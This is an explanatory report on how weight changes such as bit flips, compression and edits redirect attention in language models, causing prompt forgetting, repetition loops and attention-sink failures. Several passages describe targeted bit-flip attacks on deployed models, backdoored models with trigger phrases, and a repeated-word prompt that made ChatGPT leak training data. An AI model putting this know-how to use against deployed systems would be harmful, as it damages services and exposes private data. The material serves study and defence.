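# How small weight changes redirect attention in language models and cause forgetting or repetition loops

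## Attention, stored weights and the two failures

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its weights are the stored numbers it learned in training. Some of them control attention, the operation that draws on earlier text to predict what comes next. If a fault, an attack or a deliberate edit changes even a few weights, the model may stop responding to the question it was given, or it may repeat itself until the software running it cuts it off. Researchers have documented both failures, but in many studies they examined only the output, so it is unclear whether attention was involved.

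*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" to show how a language model produces an answer. A sound model writes "Charles Darwin" and stops. A damaged copy might write a well-formed paragraph on the care of roses, with no mention of Darwin or any book, which would be a case of prompt forgetting. Another damaged copy might repeat "Charles Darwin wrote the book." for pages, which would be a repetition loop.

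### One token at a time

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in the tokens so far, called its context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then picks either the most probable token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a good model gives "Charles" a high probability after the question about Darwin's book. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the likely next word.

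The model's own output therefore becomes part of its input. Early in an answer, the question makes up most of the context. Once the model has written 980 tokens in response to a 20-token question, 98 percent of the context is its own output, and anything odd in that output feeds into every later prediction.

A model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token. It learns to do so from its training text, which usually consists of documents joined end to end with these tokens at the boundaries (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*). If the model never produces the token, only an outside limit on length stops the output. *Non-Halting Queries* (2024) proves that the model never halts on its own if the program always takes the most probable token and a repeating cycle has run for longer than the model's context window. From then on, the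 model receives the same input at the same point of every cycle, so it must return the same next token.

### How a head divides its attention

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Every layer contains several attention heads. Each head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them into the current token's vector. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion trained weights, has 126 layers of 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads in total.

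Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, an earlier draft of the same textbook, build the head from four matrices of weights. Write $x_i$ for the vector of the current token and $x_j$ for the vector of any token up to and including it. The query matrix $W^Q$ converts the current token's vector into a query. The key matrix $W^K$ and the value matrix $W^V$ convert each available token's vector into a key and a value:

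$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The head compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides the result by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vector, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. That gives the attention score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention shares $\alpha_{ij}$, which are all positive and add up to 1:

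$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the shares. Raising one token's score by a point multiplies the ratio of its share to each other token's share by about 2.7. The shares always add up to 1, so one token can gain share only if others lose it. Tokens after the current one get no share because the model sets their scores to minus infinity before applying softmax.

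In the last step the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its share, and passes the sum through the output matrix $W^O$:

$$\text{head output} = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. A damaged value matrix can therefore fill a head's output with nonsense without changing any of that head's attention shares. In the original 2017 transformer, from which current language models descend, vectors had 512 entries and queries, keys and values had 64, so a single head's four matrices held 131,072 weights, half of them in each pair.

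In most trained models, the first token receives a large share of attention whatever that token is, so the shares do not always reflect meaning. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. Papers tend to call the shares "attention weights", which makes them easy to confuse with the stored weights used to compute them.

### The rest of the layer

Each component of a layer, including each attention head, reads a token's vector and adds its output to it rather than overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream. An error added in an early layer is therefore still present, in some form, when later layers read the stream.

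After the attention heads run, the layer applies its MLP (multilayer perceptron, called a "feedforward layer" in the textbook). The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, using the same weights at every position. It widens the vector, from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original transformer, sets the negative entries to zero and narrows the vector again. Newer models vary the zeroing step. A "neuron" in a language model usually means one entry of the widened vector.

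Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens, so "Origin" and "Species" can influence a later word only through attention heads. After the last layer, another matrix converts the latest token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token.

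While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache and computes new ones only for the token it has just produced. This saves a lot of computation, but if someone corrects a faulty weight partway through an answer, the keys already computed with it stay faulty for the rest of that answer unless the program rebuilds the cache.

### Prompt forgetting and repetition loops

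Prompt forgetting occurs when a model's output no longer depends on the question, even though the question is still in its context. If a program has cut the question from the context to save space, the program caused the failure, so it doesn't count as prompt forgetting.

A single off-topic answer is weak evidence of prompt forgetting, because a model can use a question and still answer it badly. A better test is to change the question and see whether anything after it changes. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, puts two different prompts before the same human-written continuation and compares the model's internal vectors along that continuation. Since the later text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. If the model wrote its own continuations, the comparison would be harder to interpret, because an answer that already mentions Darwin can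 keep later sentences on Darwin even if the question no longer has any effect.

Even in a healthy model, attention to the prompt normally fades somewhat as the reply gets longer. If a head divided its attention equally among all tokens, a prompt of $P$ tokens would receive a share of $P/(P+t)$ after $t$ further tokens, so a 20-token question would receive 10 percent after 180 tokens of answer. Trained heads do not divide attention equally, so this is a reference point rather than a prediction for any given model. Still, it suggests that the timing of a failure can help identify its cause. A model that drifts from its instructions over several thousand tokens may have nothing wrong with its weights, but normal fading does not explain why a model would write about roses from the first word of its reply.

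Prompt forgetting is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, an older term for the loss of trained knowledge when later training overwrites it. In prompt forgetting, the model fails to use its context, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. A model with catastrophic forgetting may process the question about *The Origin of Species* but no longer have the name of the book's author. A model with prompt forgetting may still have the name but not produce it, because the question has no effect on its output. Prompting does not update a model's weights, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put it in the January draft of *Speech and Language Processing*; it changes only the context and the activity inside the network. Adding the missing fact to the prompt is a rough way to tell the two failures apart, because it should help a model that has lost the fact and do little for one that ignores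 its prompt.

A repetition loop is output that repeats the same content until a length limit stops it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms found in Google's Gemma 4 models. In a tight loop, the model repeats the exact same text. In a soft loop, the model repeats the content while the structure around it, such as the numbering of a list, continues to advance. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model produced a mostly correct list up to number 47 and then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

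They counted such cases with a detector that reports a tight loop when a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output, and a soft loop when at least four consecutive lines match after it strips the numbering. Compared with human judgment on 81 outputs, about one in eight of its detections was false, and it missed nearly one in five loops. Loop rates in this literature depend on rules like these, so a difference of a few percentage points between two studies may mean little. An output with no detected loop may also be wrong or unfinished.

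*LoopGuard* (2026) describes repetition loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape once they start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) demonstrates this by giving a model a text that repeats one sentence about a peaceful cemetery. With each repetition, the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence's next word, and the probabilities soon level off close to certainty.

Models can loop even when their weights are undamaged. The Gemma 4 models looped as Google released them, in 7 of 8 attempts for the worst combination of model and prompt. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe looping became less common as models and their training data improved, but came back with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A loop is therefore a reason to check the weights, but not proof that they have changed.

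### How weights change after training

This report covers weight changes that come from something other than further training, which changes weights deliberately and usually many at once. Ordinary use of a model doesn't change its weights.

A hardware fault in memory can reverse one of the bits that store a weight (a bit flip), and the model will go on computing with the altered number. Most bit flips probably do little, since large models have redundant weights. But when *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated random flips in OPT-125M, a small model, 26 of 500 trials ended in catastrophic failure.

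An attacker can choose which bit to flip by downloading an open-weight model, searching it for the places where a flip does most harm, and then targeting the same places in a copy that a company is running. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated such attacks and found that one flipped bit can make a single output, often a line break, dominate the model's replies to many different questions. This resembles prompt forgetting, but they recorded the outputs and did not measure attention.

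Compression, which people use to make a model cheaper to run, also changes the weights. Quantization rounds them to a coarser set of values, and pruning removes some of them. Compression affects far more weights than a bit flip does, though it may change each one only slightly. A bit flip can change a weight by a very large amount. In a common 8-bit format, for example, flipping the top bit turns a stored 3 into −125.

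Finally, someone may edit the weights by hand, without retraining, to change a particular behavior. Lazaridis and colleagues did this to stop repetition loops, and in one Gemma 4 model they needed to change only three of 430,080 neurons.

### From damaged output to its cause

Suppose the model that should have named Darwin writes about roses, and a check shows that some of its weights have changed. How the change caused the error depends on where those weights are. If they are in a query or key matrix, the change may have pulled attention away from the question. If they are in a value matrix, the head may still attend to the question but carry over useless information. If they are in an MLP, the layer may add so large an error to the residual stream that the information the heads brought in no longer affects the output. Later heads compute their scores from that same stream, so any strange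 attention shares there may be a result of the damage rather than its source.

Attention shares are therefore a poor guide to how much of the prompt gets through. Xiang also points out that attention sinks draw large shares without carrying anything specific to the prompt.

Loops pose the same difficulty. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) cites recent work that attributes repetition both to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it, and to "repetition neurons" in the MLPs. The MLP edits to Gemma 4 reduced loops without altering any attention matrix, but this does not show that the neurons alone were responsible. An edited MLP changes the input to every later head, so the edits may have worked partly through attention. Lazaridis and colleagues do not claim to have found a complete circuit for looping. For any given failure, changed weights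 could produce the same output by redirecting attention or by some other route, so the output alone does not identify the cause.

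## How a small change to the weights moves attention

A weight change can move a head's attention only by changing the head's scores. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the change's effect on the scores is easy to calculate.

### From a changed weight to a changed score

Suppose a fault adds a matrix of changes, $\Delta^Q$, to a head's query matrix. The current token's query becomes $q_i + x_i \Delta^Q$, while the keys stay as they were. A matrix of changes to the key matrix, $\Delta^K$, does the opposite: it leaves the query alone and alters the key of every token. The score of token $j$ changes by

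$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i \Delta^Q) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\; \text{(query matrix)}, \qquad \Delta s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (x_j \Delta^K)}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\; \text{(key matrix)}$$

If both matrices change, the two effects add up, together with a further term that multiplies one change by the other.

A bit flip changes only one weight. If it adds $\delta$ to the weight in row $a$ and column $b$, most of the products vanish and the formulas shrink to

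$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\delta \, x_i[a] \, k_j[b]}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\; \text{(query weight)}, \qquad \Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\delta \, q_i[b] \, x_j[a]}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\; \text{(key weight)}$$

Here $x_i[a]$ is entry $a$ of the current token's vector, $k_j[b]$ is entry $b$ of token $j$'s key, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Even a modest $\delta$ can change an earlier token's score a lot if that token's relevant entry is large, but the score doesn't change if the entry is zero. With keys of 64 entries, $x_i[a] = 1$ and $k_j[b] = 2$, adding 0.1 to a query weight raises the score by 0.025, which hardly matters.

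Before comparing queries and keys, many current models also rotate them by an angle that depends on each token's position. The rotation mixes entry $b$ with one other entry, so the change in score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

If a bit in the key matrix flips halfway through an answer, it affects only the keys computed afterward. The question's keys are already in the KV cache and stay correct. A flip in the query matrix affects how the model reads the whole context from then on, because the model compares each new query with every key in the cache.

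Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in the weights of three models and also found that timing mattered. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, average accuracy fell from 76.3 to 74.9 percent when the flip came before the model read the prompt, but only to 75.8 percent when it came just before the first token of the answer. They flipped bits throughout the model, so the difference reflects every kind of damage to the cached prompt, not just damaged keys.

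### From changed scores to changed shares

Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in token $j$'s score. Softmax divides every token's exponential by the same total, so the total cancels out of the ratio between two tokens' shares:

$$\frac{\alpha'_j}{\alpha'_k} = \frac{e^{s_j + \Delta_j}}{e^{s_k + \Delta_k}} = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} \, e^{\Delta_j - \Delta_k}$$

In words, the change multiplies the ratio of the two shares by the exponential of the difference between their score changes. Take a head that gives the first token a score of 4, the question 3 and some recent text 2, and suppose that damage lowers the question's score by 3:

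| | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 4 | 66.5% | 4 | 86.7% |
| Question | 3 | 24.5% | 0 | 1.6% |
| Recent text | 2 | 9.0% | 2 | 11.7% |

The ratio of the question's share to the first token's falls from 0.37 to 0.018, a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. The first token's share rises by 20 percentage points even though its score is unchanged. Raising the scores of the first token and the recent text by 3 each, while leaving the question's score alone, would give the same shares, so it is impossible to tell from the shares alone which scores changed. This example treats the question as a single token, but the same arithmetic holds for the combined share of a 20-token question if all 20 scores fall by the same amount.

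If a token's score changes by a small amount $\Delta_j$, its share of attention $\alpha_j$ changes by about $\alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j) \Delta_j$. Lowering the score by 0.1 reduces the token's share by about 2.5 percentage points if it had half the attention, but by only about 0.1 points if it had 99 percent. A small score change therefore shifts attention less in a head that already concentrates on one token than in a head that divides its attention.

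Some weight changes cannot move attention, because they shift every score equally. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has heads that add a learned constant, called a bias, to each query and each key. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) expand the model's attention score into four terms. The two that contain the key bias are the same for every earlier token, so changing only the key bias leaves each token's share of attention the same, apart from rounding. Changing the query bias can move attention, because the head multiplies that bias by each token's key, which varies between tokens.

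### How large a change one bit can make

In the example, the question lost its share of attention because its score fell by 3. With the entries used earlier (1 in the current token's vector and 2 in the key), a single query weight would have to fall by 12 to lower the score that much, even if the other tokens' keys had a zero at that position. Most trained weights are far smaller than 1, so rounding one changes it by much less than 12. Flipping one bit of a weight can change it by 12 or more, depending on the number format and which bit flips.

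Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that store a whole number $e$, and seven fraction bits $m$. Together they stand for

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e - 127} \times 1.m$$

A weight of $2^{-6}$, about 0.016, has a stored exponent of 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping the exponent's top bit raises the exponent to 249 and the weight to $2^{122}$, about $5 \times 10^{36}$. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that bit, so the flip makes nearly all trained weights larger in magnitude, normally by a factor of $2^{128}$.

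Flipping any of the other 15 bits has far less effect. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) show in *RangeGuard* that flipping the sign changes a number by twice its own size, and flipping one fraction bit changes it by at most half its size. Flipping a lower exponent bit can multiply a weight or shrink it almost to zero. For the weight of $2^{-6}$, though, only flipping the top exponent bit gives a result above 0.25. In float16, which has only five exponent bits, the worst flip turns $2^{-6}$ into 1,024.

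Weights from 1 up to 2 are a special case because the flip fills their exponent with ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and undefined results. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives about $3.1 \times 10^{38}$ as the result for 1.5 in the 32-bit format, but under the format's standard the result is undefined ("not a number"). An undefined value usually spreads through later calculations and makes the failure obvious, whereas a huge but valid number can leave the model running.

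If the weight that became $2^{122}$ is in a query matrix, it changes each token's score in proportion to one entry of the token's key. The change is so large that it overwhelms the head's original scores, and softmax gives practically all the attention to the token with the most extreme entry. That entry may have nothing to do with the question. If the multiplication overflows, the scores become infinite and the attention shares undefined. Some recent models rescale each query and key before comparing them, which keeps the scores finite but doesn't restore the information lost to the query's huge entry.

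When weights are stored as eight-bit integers, the model file holds a whole number from −128 to 127 for each weight, plus a scale that many weights share, and the program multiplies the two. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 3 into −125. With a scale of 0.001, the weight moves from 0.003 to −0.125, which is a big change relative to the original weight but stays within the range the format allows. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) describes a flip as adding an error to an integer but multiplying a floating-point number. The shared scale is a weak point because it is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there changes every weight that uses it.

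In the running example, this integer flip would lower the question's score by only 0.03. To lower it by 3, the current token's vector would need an entry of about 94 instead of 1. Integer flips can still do serious harm if they hit the right weights. *AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) broke an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B with three such flips.

Experiments confirm that flipping the top exponent bit does the most damage. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), flipping it in 32-bit numbers silently corrupted the output in up to 23.4 percent of tests on GPT-2 and 24.2 percent on Llama 3.2, which was 26.5 and 95.8 times the rate for low-order bits. Flipping the neighboring sign bit did much less damage, because later steps often masked the change. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in float16. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3.5-mini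 scored 62.8 percent with flips in the top exponent bit and at least 80.5 percent with flips in any other. In both studies, the flips changed intermediate values in a calculation rather than stored weights. A flip changes a number the same way in either case, but a damaged weight keeps doing damage until someone restores it.

### Where the change sits

The formulas above cover changes to the query and key matrices. Changes to other weights can also move attention, or can damage the information a head passes on without moving its attention.

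| Changed weights | That head's attention shares | What that head carries | Other heads in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | Change | Changes with the shares | No change |
| Key matrix | Change | Changes with the shares | Change if they use the same key matrix |
| Value matrix | No change | Changes | Change if they use the same value matrix |
| Output matrix | No change | Changes on its way out | No change |
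| Normalization gain before attention | Change | Changes | Change |
| Any weight in an earlier layer | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The table describes one layer. Damage to a head's value matrix leaves that head's attention shares intact, but it can still move the attention of heads in later layers, because the head's altered output reaches them through the residual stream.

Many current models save memory by letting several heads use the same keys. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight key matrices, so four heads share each one. Changing a weight in a query matrix affects one head, while changing one in a key matrix affects four. The four heads compare the same damaged key with different queries, so the damage may raise a token's score in one head and lower it in another. The average score over the heads could then look almost normal even though the score in each head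 has shifted.

**Normalization gains.** Before attention, the layer rescales each token's vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. Doubling one gain has the same effect as doubling the matching row in each of the layer's query, key and value matrices. In Llama 3 8B, those rows contain 6,144 weights in total. Gains affect each attention score twice, through the query and through the key, so doubling all the gains in a layer would multiply its scores by four.

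Suppose a flipped weight in an early MLP writes an enormous number into one entry of a token's vector. Later layers rescale the vector to its standard size, which reduces that number but shrinks every other entry almost to zero. If the same thing happens to all the tokens, their vectors become nearly identical, apart from a possible difference in sign. Later heads then have little to distinguish the tokens by, so their attention loses its selectivity even though their own query and key matrices are undamaged. Ko and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism, in which attention spreads a corrupted value to other tokens while the residual stream and normalization preserve it across layers.

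### Giving a head uniform attention

The formula also predicts that shrinking a head's query and key matrices evens out its attention. Multiplying both by 0.1 multiplies every score by 0.01, so scores of 4, 3 and 2 become 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The shares become 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 percent, so the head still carries information from all three tokens but weights them almost equally instead of selecting among them.

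In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this method on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger phrase. They scaled the query and key matrices of one head at a time towards zero and measured how often the trigger still worked. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year 2024", making one head's attention uniform in the most sensitive layer cut the backdoor's success rate by 40 percent on average. After they trained two more backdoors into the same model, the same kind of change cut the original backdoor's success rate by 94 percent.

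In a second model, the effect of changing a head's query and key matrices depended heavily on the layer, and further training changed which layer was more sensitive. Making a single head's attention uniform cut the success rate by an average of 97 percent in layer 5 but only 19 percent in layer 7. After further training with new backdoors, the pattern reversed, with cuts of 22 percent in layer 5 and 96 percent in layer 7.

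An average of 97 percent across a layer means that making almost any one head in it uniform was enough to disable the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each head has its own function. A uniform head may simply add enough noise to the residual stream to disrupt later computation. Lin and colleagues measured only whether the backdoor fired, so the experiment doesn't directly test prompt forgetting or repetition loops.

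Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, searched a family of small research models called Pythia for attention heads that help with ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a model with 14 million weights, two heads in the third layer directed attention from "lamb" to the word before it. Rivière and Trott set these heads' query and key matrices entirely to zero and checked how well the model's vectors still matched human judgments of the words' meanings. Relative to the intact model, the match fell by about 21 percentage points more than when they zeroed the same matrices in two other heads in that layer.

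When the test was repeated on the six most promising heads in a model with 410 million weights and 384 heads, the effect was about 30 times smaller, and it disappeared in the layer that had performed best. One suggested explanation is that the larger model has other heads with overlapping functions. If so, losing one head's selectivity should matter less in large models, although Backdoor Collapse shows that it can still matter a great deal in models with around 7 billion weights.

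### Moved attention does not locate the change

A study of knowledge editing shows that changing weights outside the attention heads can make unchanged heads distribute their attention abnormally. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) changed a single MLP matrix in layer 5 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to make it place the Eiffel Tower in New York. The edit worked, but the model also tended to answer "New York" to unrelated questions whenever the prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, the model favored the right answer over the planted one in 80 percent of cases before editing and in 12 percent afterwards.

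Wang and colleagues found that heads in later layers were giving the edited subject too much attention. They recorded the original model's attention shares and imposed them on ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54 percent in one test and by 90 percent in another. Much of the damage therefore came through attention, even though the edit had not changed any attention matrices. Looking for misdirected heads would not have located the fault, which was in different layers and a different kind of component.

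The GPT-2 experiments by Ran-Milo and colleagues show the same problem, because quite different changes produced similar symptoms. In the intact model, later tokens gave the first token 56 percent of their attention on average. Removing the query biases lowered this to 25 percent, and skipping all the MLPs lowered it to 28 percent. Setting to zero only the key weights that read three particular entries of the residual stream lowered it to 37 percent, while doing the same for three randomly chosen entries left it at 56 percent. A weak attention sink in GPT-2 could therefore come from a change in any of these places.

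A shift in attention after a weight change also doesn't prove that the shift did the harm. After a change to one head, later heads may both attend to different positions and carry different information. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to separate the two effects. The researchers run the intact model and record all its attention shares, then run it again with one head removed and the recorded shares forced back in, so that only the carried information can change. In their tests, this gave results similar to simply removing the head, which suggests that most of the effect there did not depend on later heads moving their attention. In the edited GPT-J model, the effect clearly did depend on moved attention, so each model has to be tested to find out which route matters.

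### Changes with no visible effect

Huang and colleagues flipped random single bits in the weights and measured accuracy on 13 tests. Average accuracy usually fell by less than 2 percentage points, with the largest losses, about 5 points, in writing code. These averages probably combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones, because only one bit in 16 can make a typical weight enormous in these formats.

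Even a flip in the top exponent bit often does no lasting harm. Ko and colleagues flipped only top exponent bits in Llama 3.2 1B, averaging about 1.5 flips per trial. Accuracy fell to near chance in 10 of 100 trials, roughly once for every 15 flips. The model has about 1 billion weights, but the test also exposed 156 billion temporary values to flips, so nearly all the flips would have hit temporary values. The result is therefore only a loose guide to the effect of damaged weights.

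A weight change can have no noticeable effect for several reasons. The damaged weight may multiply an entry that is close to zero. The head may concentrate so strongly on one token that a small shift in its scores makes no difference, or other heads may supply the same information. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, the weight may belong to an MLP that the model isn't using. Huang and colleagues found that only 20 to 30 percent of these MLPs were active in the model they tested, and that it lost less accuracy from damaged weights than a smaller, ordinary model from the same series.

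The effect of a changed weight also depends on which layer it is in. Das and colleagues found that a few layers of Llama 3 8B were very sensitive to flipped bits, while many others were resilient. A model that forgets its prompt may therefore contain a changed weight that didn't cause the failure. Restoring the original value is the most direct way to check.

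## The parameters that hold attention on the first token

A few weights near the start of a model matter far more than the rest. In at least three widely used models, the most important single weight found so far belongs to a neuron that also creates the attention sink on the first token. Damaging that weight could therefore disturb attention in almost every later layer, though it is less certain that this disturbance is what breaks the model.

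### Why spare attention goes to the first token

A head's attention shares always add up to 1, so it must attend to some token even when none is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sink tokens as a reservoir for this excess attention. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

Attention to the first token also adds little to a head's output, since sink heads usually compute a value close to zero for it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the sink then works like a volume control. If $\alpha_0$ is the first token's share and its value is zero, the head's output becomes

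$$\text{head output} \approx (1 - \alpha_0)\Big(\sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_0}\, v_j\Big) W^O$$

The sum in brackets is the average the head would pass on if the first token were absent, and the factor in front scales it down. A head that gives the first token 95 percent of its attention passes on a twentieth of that average. The first token's share depends on the current token's query, so the same head can contribute almost nothing for one token and much more for the next.

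Models can fail badly when the sink disappears. To save memory in long conversations, some programs delete the oldest tokens from the KV cache, without changing the model's weights. MIT Han Lab found that models then produced gibberish, and that permanently keeping the first four tokens let them run stably for more than 4 million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the failure as a jump of orders of magnitude in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

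### How one neuron creates the sink

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the process through Llama 2 7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. It starts in the earliest attention layers, where the first token can attend only to itself, so each head carries over that token's value unchanged. A later token receives an average of several values, and averaging different vectors cancels out much of their variation. After these layers, the first token's representation therefore differs from the others.

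The MLP in layer 1 (counting from 0) then magnifies the difference. Its neuron 7890 has unusually large incoming weights, and the first token activates it strongly, while later tokens hardly activate it. Most of the neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including one that writes to entry 2533 of the residual stream. As a result, the first token has a very large value in that entry.

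In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these extreme values through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early components add them, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and components near the end cancel them. In each model, at least 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary acquired the values when placed first, so the effect depends little on the token's meaning.

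Before the next attention step, the layer rescales the vector, which brings the enormous entry down to a moderate size and the others close to zero. In layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, entry 2533 of the first token's rescaled vector was about 1.26, while the average entry was about 0.005. With $c$ as the dominant entry, $\gamma_c$ as its normalization gain and $d$ as the number of entries in the vector, the first token's key is approximately

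$$k_0 \approx \pm \sqrt{d}\;\gamma_c\, W^K[c,:]$$

This is one row of the key matrix multiplied by a constant, so it is nearly the same for every prompt. A head forms a sink if its queries usually point in the direction of that row. The formula implies that changing the gain $\gamma_c$ or the row of each key matrix that reads entry $c$ could also weaken the sink. This fits the earlier GPT-2 experiment, in which zeroing the key weights that read three entries weakened the sink.

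Li and colleagues also created sinks in two ways. When they blocked the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, it became a sink for later tokens. Amplifying the difference between that token's attention output and the average also made it a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. Both methods also worked in Llama 3 8B.

### When repeated tokens resemble the first

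A model can put attention sinks on the wrong tokens even when its weights are undamaged. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word, could drift into unrelated text and reveal memorized training data. This is the opposite of a repetition loop, because the model fails to keep repeating. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the failure to the mechanism that marks the first token.

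In Llama 2's first layer, attention heads tend to give a token's own key a low score, so they attend more to other tokens. The first token has no others to attend to, so the head returns that token's own value. This marks the first token clearly enough for a single neuron in the same layer to separate first tokens from later ones. Sink neurons in the next layer respond to the mark by writing very large numbers into the first token's vector.

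Now suppose the prompt repeats the word "poem" many times. By the end of the run, almost all the tokens a head can attend to are copies of "poem". Their values are identical in this first layer, because the model encodes position only in queries and keys. Averaging them gives the same value back, as if "poem" stood alone at the start of the text. If the head attended equally to every token, a five-token introduction would receive only 1 percent of the attention after 500 repeats.

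Yona and colleagues prove that the resemblance becomes exact as the run grows. For a model with one layer, $k$ tokens of introduction and $n$ repeats, the last token's vector just after attention differs from that of a lone token by at most

$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is a constant that depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. The MLP that follows can enlarge the difference by no more than a constant factor, so doubling the number of repeats still halves the limit. The proof extends to models with many layers, though it does not give the number of repeats at which a particular model will fail. In the four models they tested, it took between 450 and 4,000 repeats to induce a sink.

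They also found that in several layers of Llama 2, ranging from layer 2 to layer 31, repeated copies of "the" received shares of attention comparable to those of the first token in an ordinary sentence. Setting the sink neurons' activity to zero sharply shrank the vectors for both the first token and the repeated ones in Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. This links the neurons to the huge vectors, but the ablation results include only vector sizes, not attention shares or text quality.

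The proposed patch preserves the attention sink at the first token and doesn't change the stored weights. While the model reads a prompt, the patch copies the sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and imposes it on every later token. It also stops new sinks from forming during generation. Scores on five standard tests changed little. The largest drop was 1.83 points, for Llama 1 on a test of truthfulness, and Llama 2 gained almost a point on a test of general knowledge.

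The evidence that the patch prevents divergence consists of example outputs, not a success rate. Some words, such as "dust", never produced sinks in Llama 2, no matter how often they appeared. But pairs of different tokens that rely on the same head, such as "Sch Com", could trigger the neurons without repetition, so a filter for repeated words would miss them. It is still unclear how misplaced sinks lead a model to reveal training data.

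### Zeroing a single weight

Separate research found the same neurons while looking for weights that a model cannot work without. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the first Llama 7B model to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger ones, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

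They call such a weight a super weight. It connects one MLP neuron to one entry of the residual stream, and in the three models that both groups examined, that neuron is also a sink neuron:

| Model | Sink neurons in Yona and colleagues | Super weight in Yu and colleagues | Repeats needed for a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Layer 2: 7003 | Layer 2: neuron 7003 to entry 3968 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | Layer 1: 7890 and 10411 | Layer 1: neuron 7890 to entry 2533 | 1,000 |
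| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Layer 1: 7310 and 8572 | Layer 1: neuron 7310 to entry 2070 | 1,200 |

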